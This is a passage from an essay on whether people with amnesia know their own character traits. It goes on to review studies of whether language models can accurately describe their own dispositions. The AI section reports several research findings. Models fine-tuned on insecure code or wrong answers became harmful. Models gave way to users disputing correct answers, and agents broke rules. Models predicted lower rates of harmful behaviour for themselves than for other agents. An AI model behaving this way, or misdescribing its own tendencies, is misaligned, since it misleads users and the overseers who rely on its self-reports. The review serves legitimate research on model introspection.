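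- thinking of the person one knows about as "I"
- having a source of knowledge that other people lack
- feeling that the trait is one's own

Klein and Nichols illustrate the use of "I" with an example adapted from the philosopher John Perry. Hector learns that Hector is about to be attacked by a bear, but he will not run unless he also realises that he is Hector. Perry's original 1977 paper includes a more relevant case, in which an amnesiac called Rudolf Lingens is lost in a library and reads a biography of himself. If the book says that Lingens is stubborn, he learns something true about his own character but does not think "I am stubborn".

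No patient discussed so far is in that position. D.B. explained his ratings in sentences that began with "I", and P.J.M. wrote "I am" statements without difficulty. But people can think of themselves as "I" without knowing themselves well. For example, a man who believes everything his flatterers tell him also thinks "I am generous", though he may know less about himself than his biographer does.

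### Evidence that other people lack

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people learn what they themselves are like in much the same way as they learn what others are like, largely by noticing what a person says and does. On that view, nobody has a special way of knowing their own character, whether or not they have amnesia.

In *Knowing Yourself*, the philosopher Quassim Cassam agrees that people infer their traits from evidence but denies that behaviour is the only evidence. The chapter is part of a larger project in which, according to a review of his book *Self-Knowledge for Humans*, he wants philosophers to pay more attention to "substantial self-knowledge", or knowledge of one's character, aptitudes and deepest values. Philosophers have tended to study easier cases, such as knowing that you believe you are wearing socks.

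Cassam invents a man called Woody, who wonders whether he is fastidious. Woody imagines his teenagers' bedrooms and feels dismay and irritation. He recalls leaving his desk untidy yesterday, feels the same, and wants to tidy it. When he thinks about tomorrow, he dwells on restoring order. From these reactions he infers that he cares about tidiness. He needs a second inference to conclude that he is fastidious, and may wonder whether he has obsessive-compulsive disorder instead.

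Woody's friends can judge only by what he says and does, unless he tells them how he feels. So he has evidence they lack, even though he and they both reach their conclusions by inference.

Most of this evidence would still be available to someone with amnesia. Woody would lose the memory of his desk but could still imagine the bedrooms and notice his irritation. He would have more trouble knowing whether the irritation was typical of him, because anybody can be irritable on a bad day. To infer a lasting trait from today's reaction, he would need either some stored knowledge of himself or the assumption that today was an ordinary day, which people do make according to the simulation account.

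Woody's reasoning is also too slow to be how people usually answer a questionnaire. Students in the priming experiments judged a trait in about two seconds, which leaves little time to imagine a bedroom and rule out a disorder. Cassam's account is more plausible as an account of how someone first forms an opinion of himself, which he can later report without repeating the reasoning.

If Cassam is right about what traits are, the informants' ratings are a less secure standard than they seem. A man who labels every file because he fears his boss behaves like a fastidious man, but tidiness does not matter to him. If his daughter called him fastidious, he could correctly disagree. He is still not the final authority on his own character. His family can judge whether he is talkative at least as well as he can, because that depends almost entirely on how much he talks.

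### Reporting a trait and committing oneself to it

Some philosophers reserve the term "first-person" for knowledge that does not rest on evidence. *Moran on self-knowledge and practical agency* describes Richard Moran's book *Authority and Estrangement* as an attempt to explain such knowledge, which is not inferred and carries special authority.

Moran contrasts theoretical and deliberative questions about one's own mind. Someone who walks into the kitchen and forgets why may ask the theoretical question "What was I about to do?", which he answers by discovering an intention he already had. If he asks the deliberative question "What am I going to do now?", he answers it by making a decision. Moran borrows from Sartre the example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler treats his resolution as a psychological fact and estimates how likely it is to hold, he is doing something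 that any observer could do, whereas only he can renew the resolution.

"Am I considerate?" is mostly a theoretical question, because deciding to be considerate this afternoon doesn't settle whether someone has been a considerate person for 40 years. If first-person knowledge has to come from making up one's mind, hardly anyone has first-person knowledge of their traits, with or without amnesia.

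People do mix the two questions, however. D.B.'s remark that he always tries to be considerate reports a habit, but it also sounds like a commitment. A biographer could record that commitment, but only he can make it. Amnesia need not defeat it. He will soon forget making it, but if he cares about the same things tomorrow, he can make it again, and he may keep to it for years without remembering that he ever made it before. Even if he is sincere, his report of the habit may be inaccurate.

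Corbi (2007) objects that Moran draws the contrast in the wrong place, and that much of what Moran describes as an interplay between the two attitudes takes place within the deliberative one. Other critics have asked what is supposed to be wrong with looking at oneself as a spectator would. Moran takes up that question in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, and also asks whether a spectator's stance evades responsibility for one's own attitudes. The worry about evasion makes sense for the gambler but has less force for a patient answering a questionnaire, because the psychologist has asked him what he is like, not what he intends to do about it.

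### R.B., who recalled events that did not feel like his

A person might have both the word "I" and private evidence but still not feel that a trait belongs to him. The most informative case is R.B., a 43-year-old man with a master's degree in physics, who was working as an electronics engineer when a car hit his bicycle in 2002. Klein and Nichols report that he lost his memory of only a few days around the accident and later recovered some of it. He could recall earlier events at will, including when and where they happened, and other people confirmed the memories that the researchers could check.

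But the events did not feel as if they had happened to him. He could clearly picture himself as a child with his family on a beach in New London, yet he felt "as if I was looking at a photo of someone else's vacation". He could relive studying with friends in a lounge at MIT, and he knew intellectually that the student was him, but the memory seemed like something his parents might have told him about their own college days. When he had to learn to walk again, he was not sad about what he had lost, because he felt as though he was learning for the first time. The feeling of ownership returned to one memory at a time, in no order that he could see. After about eight months, all of them seemed to be his.

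Klein and Nichols conclude that remembering an event normally combines the content of the memory with a separate sense that the experience was one's own. D.B. had lost the content, whereas R.B. kept it but lost the sense of ownership. Recalling one's past behaviour is therefore not enough to make it feel like one's own.

R.B.'s case also tests the first premise. If people need to experience their past behaviour as their own to know their traits in the first person, his traits should have seemed to him like somebody else's. Klein asked him whether he could recall who he was, what he had been like and what he was like now, and whether those traits felt like his own. R.B. replied, "Yes, I definitely have no identity problem."

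Klein and Nichols take this answer to mean that his sense of his own character was intact, but the evidence is thin. Klein had asked several things at once, R.B. mentioned no traits, and the paper reports no trait ratings by him or anyone who knew him. He also felt full ownership of his memories from after the accident, so he experienced some of his recent behaviour as his own. The case counts against the first premise, but less decisively than it would if R.B. had felt no ownership of any of his past memories and had then rated himself on D.B.'s 60 words.

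The philosopher Rebecca Roache, in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, doubts that R.B.'s memories lacked only a sense of ownership. R.B. said that recalling MIT had "the feeling of imagining", so perhaps his memories did not feel like memories at all. Roache compares him to George Harrison, who heard the song "He's So Fine", forgot hearing it, and later mistook his memory of it for an idea of his own when he wrote "My Sweet Lord".

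Klein (2016), in *Lost feeling of ownership of one's mental states*, replies with more quotations from the interviews. R.B. said he felt he was watching a film about himself that he had not made. He could tell these scenes apart from his memories of life after the accident, which felt like his own past. Klein adds that, if Roache is right, a huge number of imaginings must have turned into memories within months. This does not answer Roache, who accepts that they were memories all along and says only that they felt like imaginings. Either way, R.B. could not experience his earlier behaviour as his own, so the dispute makes little difference to what his case implies about traits.

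People with amnesia seem to differ in how they feel about their traits, and we cannot infer those feelings from what R.B. said about himself. P.J.M. said that she had never felt her identity was missing, while S.G. felt that he had been born again as someone new. Researchers could find out more by asking patients to rate each trait word twice, once for how well it describes them and once for how much the trait feels like their own.

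### The self as known and the self as subject

Klein's 2014 distinction between what a person knows about himself and the self that does the knowing suggests another answer. Klein argues that when someone examines himself, he makes himself an object and does not observe the subject doing the examining. On this account, a healthy woman who rates herself on 60 adjectives is describing an object, just as D.B. was, and amnesia can remove parts of the description without affecting the subject.

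An extreme case makes this somewhat plausible. Klein and Nichols cite a patient whom Störring described in 1936. After gas poisoning, the patient's awareness of anything reportedly lasted only about a second, yet within each moment he felt that he was a single, continuing person.

They suggest that the feeling of being the same person over time might rest on knowledge of one's traits, which they describe as unusually resistant to brain damage. In the 2014 paper, Klein instead holds that it does not rest on any knowledge or reasoning. If the feeling depends on trait knowledge, patients who have lost that knowledge, such as J.S., should feel it less than other people do; otherwise, they should feel it as much as anyone.

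Klein and Nichols also argue that knowing one's traits is not enough for a sense of having existed in the past. They cite an earlier description of D.B. as unaware that he had a past. That description seems too strong, because he still knew some facts about his own past. But he may have known that he was considerate without any sense that he had existed in 1960 and been considerate then.

The weakness of Klein's distinction is that the subject is so hard to study. He concedes that there is no obvious way to measure the feeling of being the same subject. The distinction therefore allows that D.B. may have had a relation to his own character that no biographer could have, but it offers no way to check whether he did.

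### Whether people with amnesia lack a self

A more radical version of the doubt is that someone without episodic memory has no proper self to know. Klein, German and colleagues attribute a similar view to John Locke, that a person's identity extends only as far back as he can remember. Taken literally, this would mean that D.B.'s identity extends back only a few minutes.

The philosopher Carl Craver argued against denying selfhood to people with amnesia in *A Preliminary Case for Amnesic Selves* (2012). He drew on cases such as K.C., who kept much that we associate with being a self, including a recognisable character and stable preferences. The question matters in practice because relatives and doctors who think a patient has no self may stop asking him what he wants.

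Roache explains that many philosophers who began from Locke's view have come to count the persistence of traits, beliefs and values, along with memory, as part of what makes someone the same person. By that standard, D.B. was still largely the man he had been before his heart attack.

Craver's case shows that a patient's statements about his character refer to a self, but not that he knows that character in a special way, or at all. K.R. also had a self, but her description of it was years out of date.

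### What each explanation would mean

Whether a patient's knowledge of his traits is first-person depends partly on how he arrives at it. The table applies the three meanings of "first-person" to the four explanations of how patients can rate their traits accurately without recalling their past.

| How the patient answers | Thinks of the person as "I" | Has a source that others lack | Feels the trait is his own |
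|---|---|---|---|
| Consults a stored summary | Yes | Yes, if he formed it partly from his own feelings | Possibly |
| Relies on unconscious traces of events | Yes | Yes, but he cannot examine it | Possibly |
| Imagines how he would act | Yes | Yes, his present reactions | Probably, since he feels the inclination as he answers |
| Repeats what others have said | Yes | No | Only if he recognises himself in what they say |

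The case for first-person knowledge is strongest for simulation. A man who imagines a long queue and finds that he would not mind it is using a reaction that only he can feel. He still has to infer that he usually reacts this way, but Woody has to make the same kind of inference.

If a patient knows her traits from a stored summary, whether that knowledge is first-person depends on how she acquired it. Suppose a woman worked out at 30 that she was an anxious person, from nights of worry that she never mentioned to anyone. At 60 she becomes amnesic and forgets those nights, but she still knows that she is anxious, and that knowledge still comes from her own experience. Another woman might hold the same opinion of herself only because her mother used to call her a worrier. The two women would give themselves the same rating, and neither might be able to say where her opinion came from.

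Unconscious traces of the patient's own experience are a harder case. They give him a source that others lack, but he would notice only that a certain answer seemed right. He could not use the traces to explain or defend that answer.

Even a patient who learns about himself from others may do more than repeat what they say. Cassam discusses a reader of *Anna Karenina* who realises he is as cold as Anna's husband, Karenin. He can notice the resemblance only if he already knows something about what he is like. Similarly, a patient whose daughter calls him stubborn may recognise himself in the description rather than just take her word for it.

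Researchers could test whether a patient knows his traits independently of what others tell him by asking about something that other people rarely see, such as anxiety. He would first rate how anxious he generally is. Then, several times a day for a month, he would record on a phone how anxious he felt at that moment, which he could do without remembering anything. If his general rating matched the average of those answers while his family wrongly believed he was calm, he could not have been repeating their opinion of him.

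## Tests of whether language models know their own dispositions

Psychologists can seldom watch a patient for long enough to check what he says about himself, so they ask a relative. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also describe their own dispositions, for example as honest or cautious, without any record of the events that formed them, but their descriptions are easier to check. A researcher can put a model in the same situation a hundred times and count how often it behaves as it said it would. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) distinguishes such direct observation, which is rare in studies of amnesia, from self-reports and informants' ratings.

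In this section, a model "knows" a disposition if its descriptions of that disposition are accurate and depend on the disposition itself, whether or not the model experiences anything.

### Weights, conversations and memory files

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. A program repeatedly gives the model a piece of text, compares its output with the output the developers want, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the wanted output more likely. Each example affects the weights, but they do not record the occasion on which the model saw it. As Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Observation to Intervention*, ordinary use does not normally change the weights, and language models have no memory of lived events.

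The woman in the invented example could also forget each kind act once she had updated her average. But she was updating her opinion of herself, whereas training changes a model's behaviour. A model trained on rude replies becomes ruder, but it won't necessarily describe itself as rude. Its rudeness may be more like a skill, which an amnesic patient can acquire without knowing that he has it.

While it answers, a model can also draw on its context, the text of the current conversation. Li and Li (2024), in *Memory, Consciousness and Large Language Model*, liken this text to episodic memory and the weights to semantic memory, and compare some amnesic patients to a model with a short context. The comparison with episodic memory is loose, since reading a transcript is not reliving an event. Still, a model starts each new conversation with nothing left of the old one, so many deployed systems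 save notes in memory files and add them to later conversations, much as a patient might keep a diary. A model with such a file could look up what it had done, so it would be a poor subject for a test of self-knowledge.

### Training a disposition and then asking about it

The most encouraging experiments give a model a new disposition and then ask the model about it. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose risky options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking, with no examples in the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that other models, trained to write code with security flaws, could state "The code I write is insecure."

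A model that has to answer "risk" or "safety" will be right half the time by chance. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models for numbers instead. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models, to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each facing a different kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each character's two options always differed on the same five attributes. The researchers gave each attribute a random importance between −100 and 100, and the character took the option with the higher weighted total.

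Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for floor area and −60 for ceiling height, leaving aside the other three attributes. If each attribute runs from 0 to 1, a flat that scores 0.9 on both gets 72 − 54 = 18. A flat that scores 0.5 for area and 0.2 for ceiling height gets 40 − 12 = 28, so Macbeth prefers the smaller flat with lower ceilings, which would be hard to guess from what people usually want.

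The models were trained on 50 choices by each character but never saw the weights behind them. The researchers used new choices to estimate how heavily each model weighed each attribute, and in separate conversations asked the model to report those weights. The estimated and reported weights correlated at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the correlations were only .10 and −.01, so common sense about flats does not explain the result. Further training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to .74 and .75.

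This is an artificial parallel to what the summary account claims about people, because many particular choices left behind a generalisation that the model could state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the model's reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring of the decision as it happens. That matters for claims about introspection but has little effect on the comparison with people, who also consult stored knowledge on the summary account.

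It is less clear that the knowledge is about the model itself. The question was about the model acting as Macbeth, and the model may have learned in training what Macbeth likes, as a reader learns about a character from a novel. The equivalent for D.B. might be rating his daughter's personality rather than his own.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that would make a model describe a trained disposition. They found that one "rank-1" change in a single layer was enough. A rank-1 change adjusts each entry in a table of the model's weights by the product of two numbers, one for its row and one for its column, so 2,000 numbers can adjust all million entries in a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Models trained this way described themselves correctly in 100% of answers about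 risk and 85% of answers about insecure code, compared with 100% and 82% after a much larger change to every layer.

The researchers then left the weights unchanged and added a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activity in one layer. This worked about as well, with 100% for risk and 87% for code. The result suggests a simple mechanism in which a constant push towards risk affects whatever the model does, including choosing gambles and describing itself. A man who feels bold today might likewise take a bet and call himself bold without consulting any knowledge of his past.

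The same vector might also make a model describe everyone else as bold. The sample questions that Bozoukov and colleagues publish are all about the model itself, so a model that did this would still have passed. The vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common. With a vector from one task, models described themselves correctly on the other in only 10% to 22% of answers. Klein and colleagues proposed that people have one special store for knowledge of their own traits, but these results show no sign of such a store in models.

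### Asking about AI agents in general

Most of a model's dispositions exist before researchers add any for a study. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested such existing dispositions with nine evaluations, covering behaviour such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. In one evaluation, a user disputed the model's correct answers, and the researchers measured how often the model gave way in each of many academic subjects. They then asked the model to predict those rates. For each model separately, they calculated the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour across situations, much as Klein and colleagues calculated D.B.'s correlation across trait words.

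They also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted that model's behaviour. The table shows the average correlations with the model's behaviour.

| Whose behaviour the answers described | Model saw only a description of the situation | Model saw the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | .04 | .24 |
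| That of AI agents in general | .16 | .28 |
| That of other models, each answering about itself | .10 | .35 |

Models described their behaviour more accurately after seeing the questions, but a model's informed answers matched other models' behaviour almost as well (.25) as its own (.27). The models therefore failed the kind of control that D.B. passed when his self-ratings were compared with other families' descriptions of their own parents.

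A model can know something specific to itself only if its behaviour differs from that of other models. To estimate how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it, Blandfort and Pawar correlated that behaviour with the average behaviour of the other models (r) and calculated the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow (c). The specific share is 1 − (r/c)². If r is .6 and c is .9, for example, the share is 56%. The share was only about 4% on a test of which academic subjects are hard for models, so failure on that test is little evidence against self-knowledge. It reached about 97% on tests of rule-breaking by agents, but direct self-reports still correlated with behaviour at only .01 and .08.

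When models saw the exact questions, they did better on those two tests answering about themselves (.11 and .22) than about agents in general (−.09 and .02). But other models' answers did about as well overall (.24 and .21), so this is not good evidence of self-knowledge either. Across all nine evaluations, a small positive signal remained after the researchers allowed for how other models behave (.12, with an interval from .05 to .20), but it could come from reading the questions well.

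Perhaps the models had the knowledge but did not report it. When Blandfort and Pawar asked about harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. On one evaluation of misuse, models denied almost everything when asked about themselves or any other named model, but gave more varied answers about agents in general. But knowledge that appears only in such general answers is not self-knowledge. Safety training may well discourage admissions, yet a question format that let models admit to bad behaviour without identifying it revealed no hidden knowledge.

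In the study, self-reports from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were no more accurate than those from smaller models, although the interval for the difference (−.12 to .17) is consistent with a modest improvement.

These results are compatible with those of Plunkett and colleagues, whose trained models clearly outperformed the untrained ones. Nobody's general idea of an AI assistant includes a random preference for low ceilings, so a model that reports one must have learned it in training. Existing tendencies are harder to test because a model can partly infer them from general knowledge. Plunkett's models also reported preferences that nobody had trained into them, at .46 and .40, but they could have guessed much of this from common sense.

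### Personality questionnaires and behaviour

Studies that give models personality questionnaires are closer to the research on patients. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote questionnaire items about habits that vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, each in a new conversation, and 151 people rated samples of the models' writing for the five traits that the questionnaire measured.

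The models' answers were consistent, with scores correlating at .965 or more across repeated runs. But they correlated with the human ratings at an average of only .09, with an interval from −.07 to .18. The earlier example of the invented father showed the same combination of high reliability and no accuracy. The correlation with the human ratings was highest for wordiness (.40), and it was −.14 for caution, the trait on which the human ratings were most reliable.

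Contreras compared different models on one trait at a time, so the .09 should be compared with Connelly and Ones's figures, not D.B.'s. People who have read a few samples of a model's writing are more like strangers than relatives, and strangers' ratings correlated with self-ratings at only .08 to .22. The .09 is therefore not far below what we might expect. But even after Contreras corrected for the unreliability of the ratings, four of the five correlations lay between −.18 and .26. Self-rated wordiness also did not predict how many words a model wrote (.12). Poor informants therefore explain little of the gap, though with only 25 models the figure for any single trait is uncertain.

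Earlier work using questionnaires designed for people had found much the same. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), models gave stable answers about their traits, but these answers did not consistently predict what the models did. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), Kocielnik, Han and colleagues suspected that the questions were too broad, since even in humans a general trait seldom correlates with a particular act at more than about .20. They asked 11 models about specific behaviour, such as how carefully they intended to turn over cards in a gambling game, and then had them carry out the tasks.

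| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Resisting or following group pressure | .47 | −.07 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in humans, but broad traits did not predict it. The model could still read its questionnaire answers while it did the task, however, so separate conversations are the better comparison with severe amnesia. In those, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation between answers and behaviour across all the tasks.

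That drop may not show a failure of self-knowledge. On group pressure, the models described themselves fairly consistently from one conversation to the other (.59), but their behaviour was not consistent (−.02), so they may have had no stable disposition to know about. In addition, the correlations come from running each model with slightly different settings and instructions, so they measure whether small shifts in self-description go with small shifts in behaviour. A model could be right about what it is usually like and still score zero.

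Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models characters to play. This made the models' self-descriptions more consistent across conversations but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions.

### Whether self-descriptions follow later training

K.C. seems to have learned that he had become quiet, while seven other patients described themselves as they used to be. With language models, researchers can change the personality themselves and measure behaviour before and after.

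In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Either kind of training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. The researchers then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. They measured both harmfulness and self-rated harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the original models scored close to 0.

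| Most recent training | Harmfulness of the model's answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | .71 | .62 |
| Correct trivia answers | .43 | .14 |
| Insecure code | .39 | .36 |
| Secure code | .24 | .23 |

The self-ratings rose and fell with the behaviour, as they would if the models had updated their views of themselves. But a model trained to answer trivia wrongly may also give the wrong answer to "Are you helpful or unhelpful?" Its self-rating would then be another example of the bad behaviour, accurate only by coincidence. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that training may have taught the models to describe themselves differently without any introspection. Asking the models to rate an ordinary assistant as well would help test this. If they called that assistant harmful too, they would have learned nothing specific to themselves.

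After retraining on correct trivia answers, the largest model was nearly harmless again (harm score .18). The published averages imply a score of about .56 for the two smaller models, although their self-ratings had fallen. These two models made the reverse of the seven patients' mistake, describing the improved character that the retraining aimed at while much of the harmful behaviour remained. The harm score may somewhat exaggerate this gap, because it counts only the worst of ten answers to each question. A usually harmless model could score badly and still be right about its typical behaviour.

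A model's self-descriptions can also lag behind its choices. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Macbeth and the other characters on Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights are public, and tested it at different points in training. Early in training, the model's choices already correlated with the intended preferences at .82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about .25. Later, these correlations were .92 and .83. The reports became more accurate although none of the training was about reporting.

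Atkinson and colleagues also looked inside the model and found that, between the two points, the learned preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the network, perhaps to where the parts that put knowledge into words could use them. Choosing and reporting also relied on more of the same components in accurate models than in inaccurate ones. The similarity between the two tasks averaged .34 in 32 accurate models and .08 in 32 inaccurate ones. This is evidence that the accurate reports depended on the preferences themselves. No brain scan has provided comparable evidence about a patient's trait ratings.

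Not every model showed the delay. Smaller Qwen models never learned to report their dispositions accurately when the researchers trained all their layers, and a Gemma model of similar size did not show the same delayed pattern. If the explanation is right, though, patients whose self-descriptions are out of date might likewise have a change in personality that is present in the brain in a form that guides behaviour but that they cannot yet put into words.

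A further difficulty is that training a model directly on records of its own behaviour changes that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried this and concluded that a model may partly describe "the model it used to be". Their results for Qwen2.5-72B fit this conclusion best, since its predictions matched its old behaviour at .95 and its new behaviour at .85. They single out Llama-3.3-70B, but its predictions matched its old behaviour at .74 and its new behaviour at .93, so they seem to fit the new behaviour better.

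### Descriptions that come from text

A model may also describe itself accurately because its training text contained the description. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model". This is true, but the model says it because of its training, without having examined its own structure. Lindsey considers such a report accurate but ungrounded, since a grounded report would change if the thing it described were different.

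In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which explains how its Claude models should behave and why. Anthropic uses the document in training, so a Claude model that describes itself as honest may be repeating it, much as a boy with developmental amnesia may repeat his mother's opinion that he is stubborn.

But the boy's mother has seen him be stubborn, whereas the constitution describes what the model is supposed to become. If the training works, the model's honest behaviour and its claim to be honest agree because the document produced both. If the training produces only the claim, the model will wrongly describe itself as honest. A man who confuses his values with his traits makes a similar mistake, except that the model's values came from somebody else.

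Blandfort and Pawar offer a broader version of this explanation for their own results. Models learn from a lot of writing about AI assistants, and their training doesn't reward them for tracking their own tendencies. They therefore describe themselves in much the same way, and the description fits most of them moderately well.

Researchers could separate the two sources by training one copy of a model on documents that describe it as cautious and on examples in which it takes risks, and another on the reverse. If the models' self-descriptions matched the documents, they would be repetition. If they matched the examples, the models would have learned something from their own behaviour, as R.J., the autistic man who could hardly recall any events, may have done.

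### The closest patient, and where the comparison fails

D.B. is a poor match for a language model because he had decades of memories before he lost them. People with developmental amnesia are a closer match because they learned whatever they know about their characters with little or no lasting memory of events, as Plunkett's models did. For the models in Blandfort and Pawar's study, the nearest human parallel may be R.J.'s stock description of his relatives, which fitted each of them moderately well. Most of the models' descriptions of themselves were no more distinctive than that, although R.J.'s description of himself was.

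The simulation account does not show that the models know their own dispositions either. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict features of its own response to a single prompt, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. Its score for predicting how it generally behaves rose only from .18 to .19. So a model can get better at predicting a single response without learning what it is usually like. According to the simulation account, an amnesic patient infers what he is usually like by assuming that his present reaction is typical.

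A model's present state differs from its dispositions, as a patient's mood differs from his character. Lindsey added patterns of activity representing particular concepts to Claude models while they were running, and the best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues found that four other models often reported such tampering when only the wording of the prompt was unusual, so the models may have been detecting oddness in general. Even a model that always identified the added concept would not thereby know whether it tends to give in to pressure.

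The comparison with amnesia fails most clearly on the source of self-descriptions. Blandfort and Pawar remark that no human respondent has learned about himself from descriptions of other respondents. A patient's family may flatter him or be wrong, but they are describing him, whereas much of the text about AI assistants that a model is trained on describes earlier models. Developers can also train a model's self-description directly without changing its behaviour, which no one can do to a patient.

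It is also uncertain which character a model describes when it rates itself. D.B. was one man, with a daughter who had known him for 48 years. The same model can run in thousands of conversations at once, and an instruction at the start of any one can make it play a different character. A patient whose self-ratings disagree with his behaviour is wrong about himself, but a model's may disagree because the questionnaire and the task brought out different characters. The self-ratings could then still be accurate for the character that gave them.
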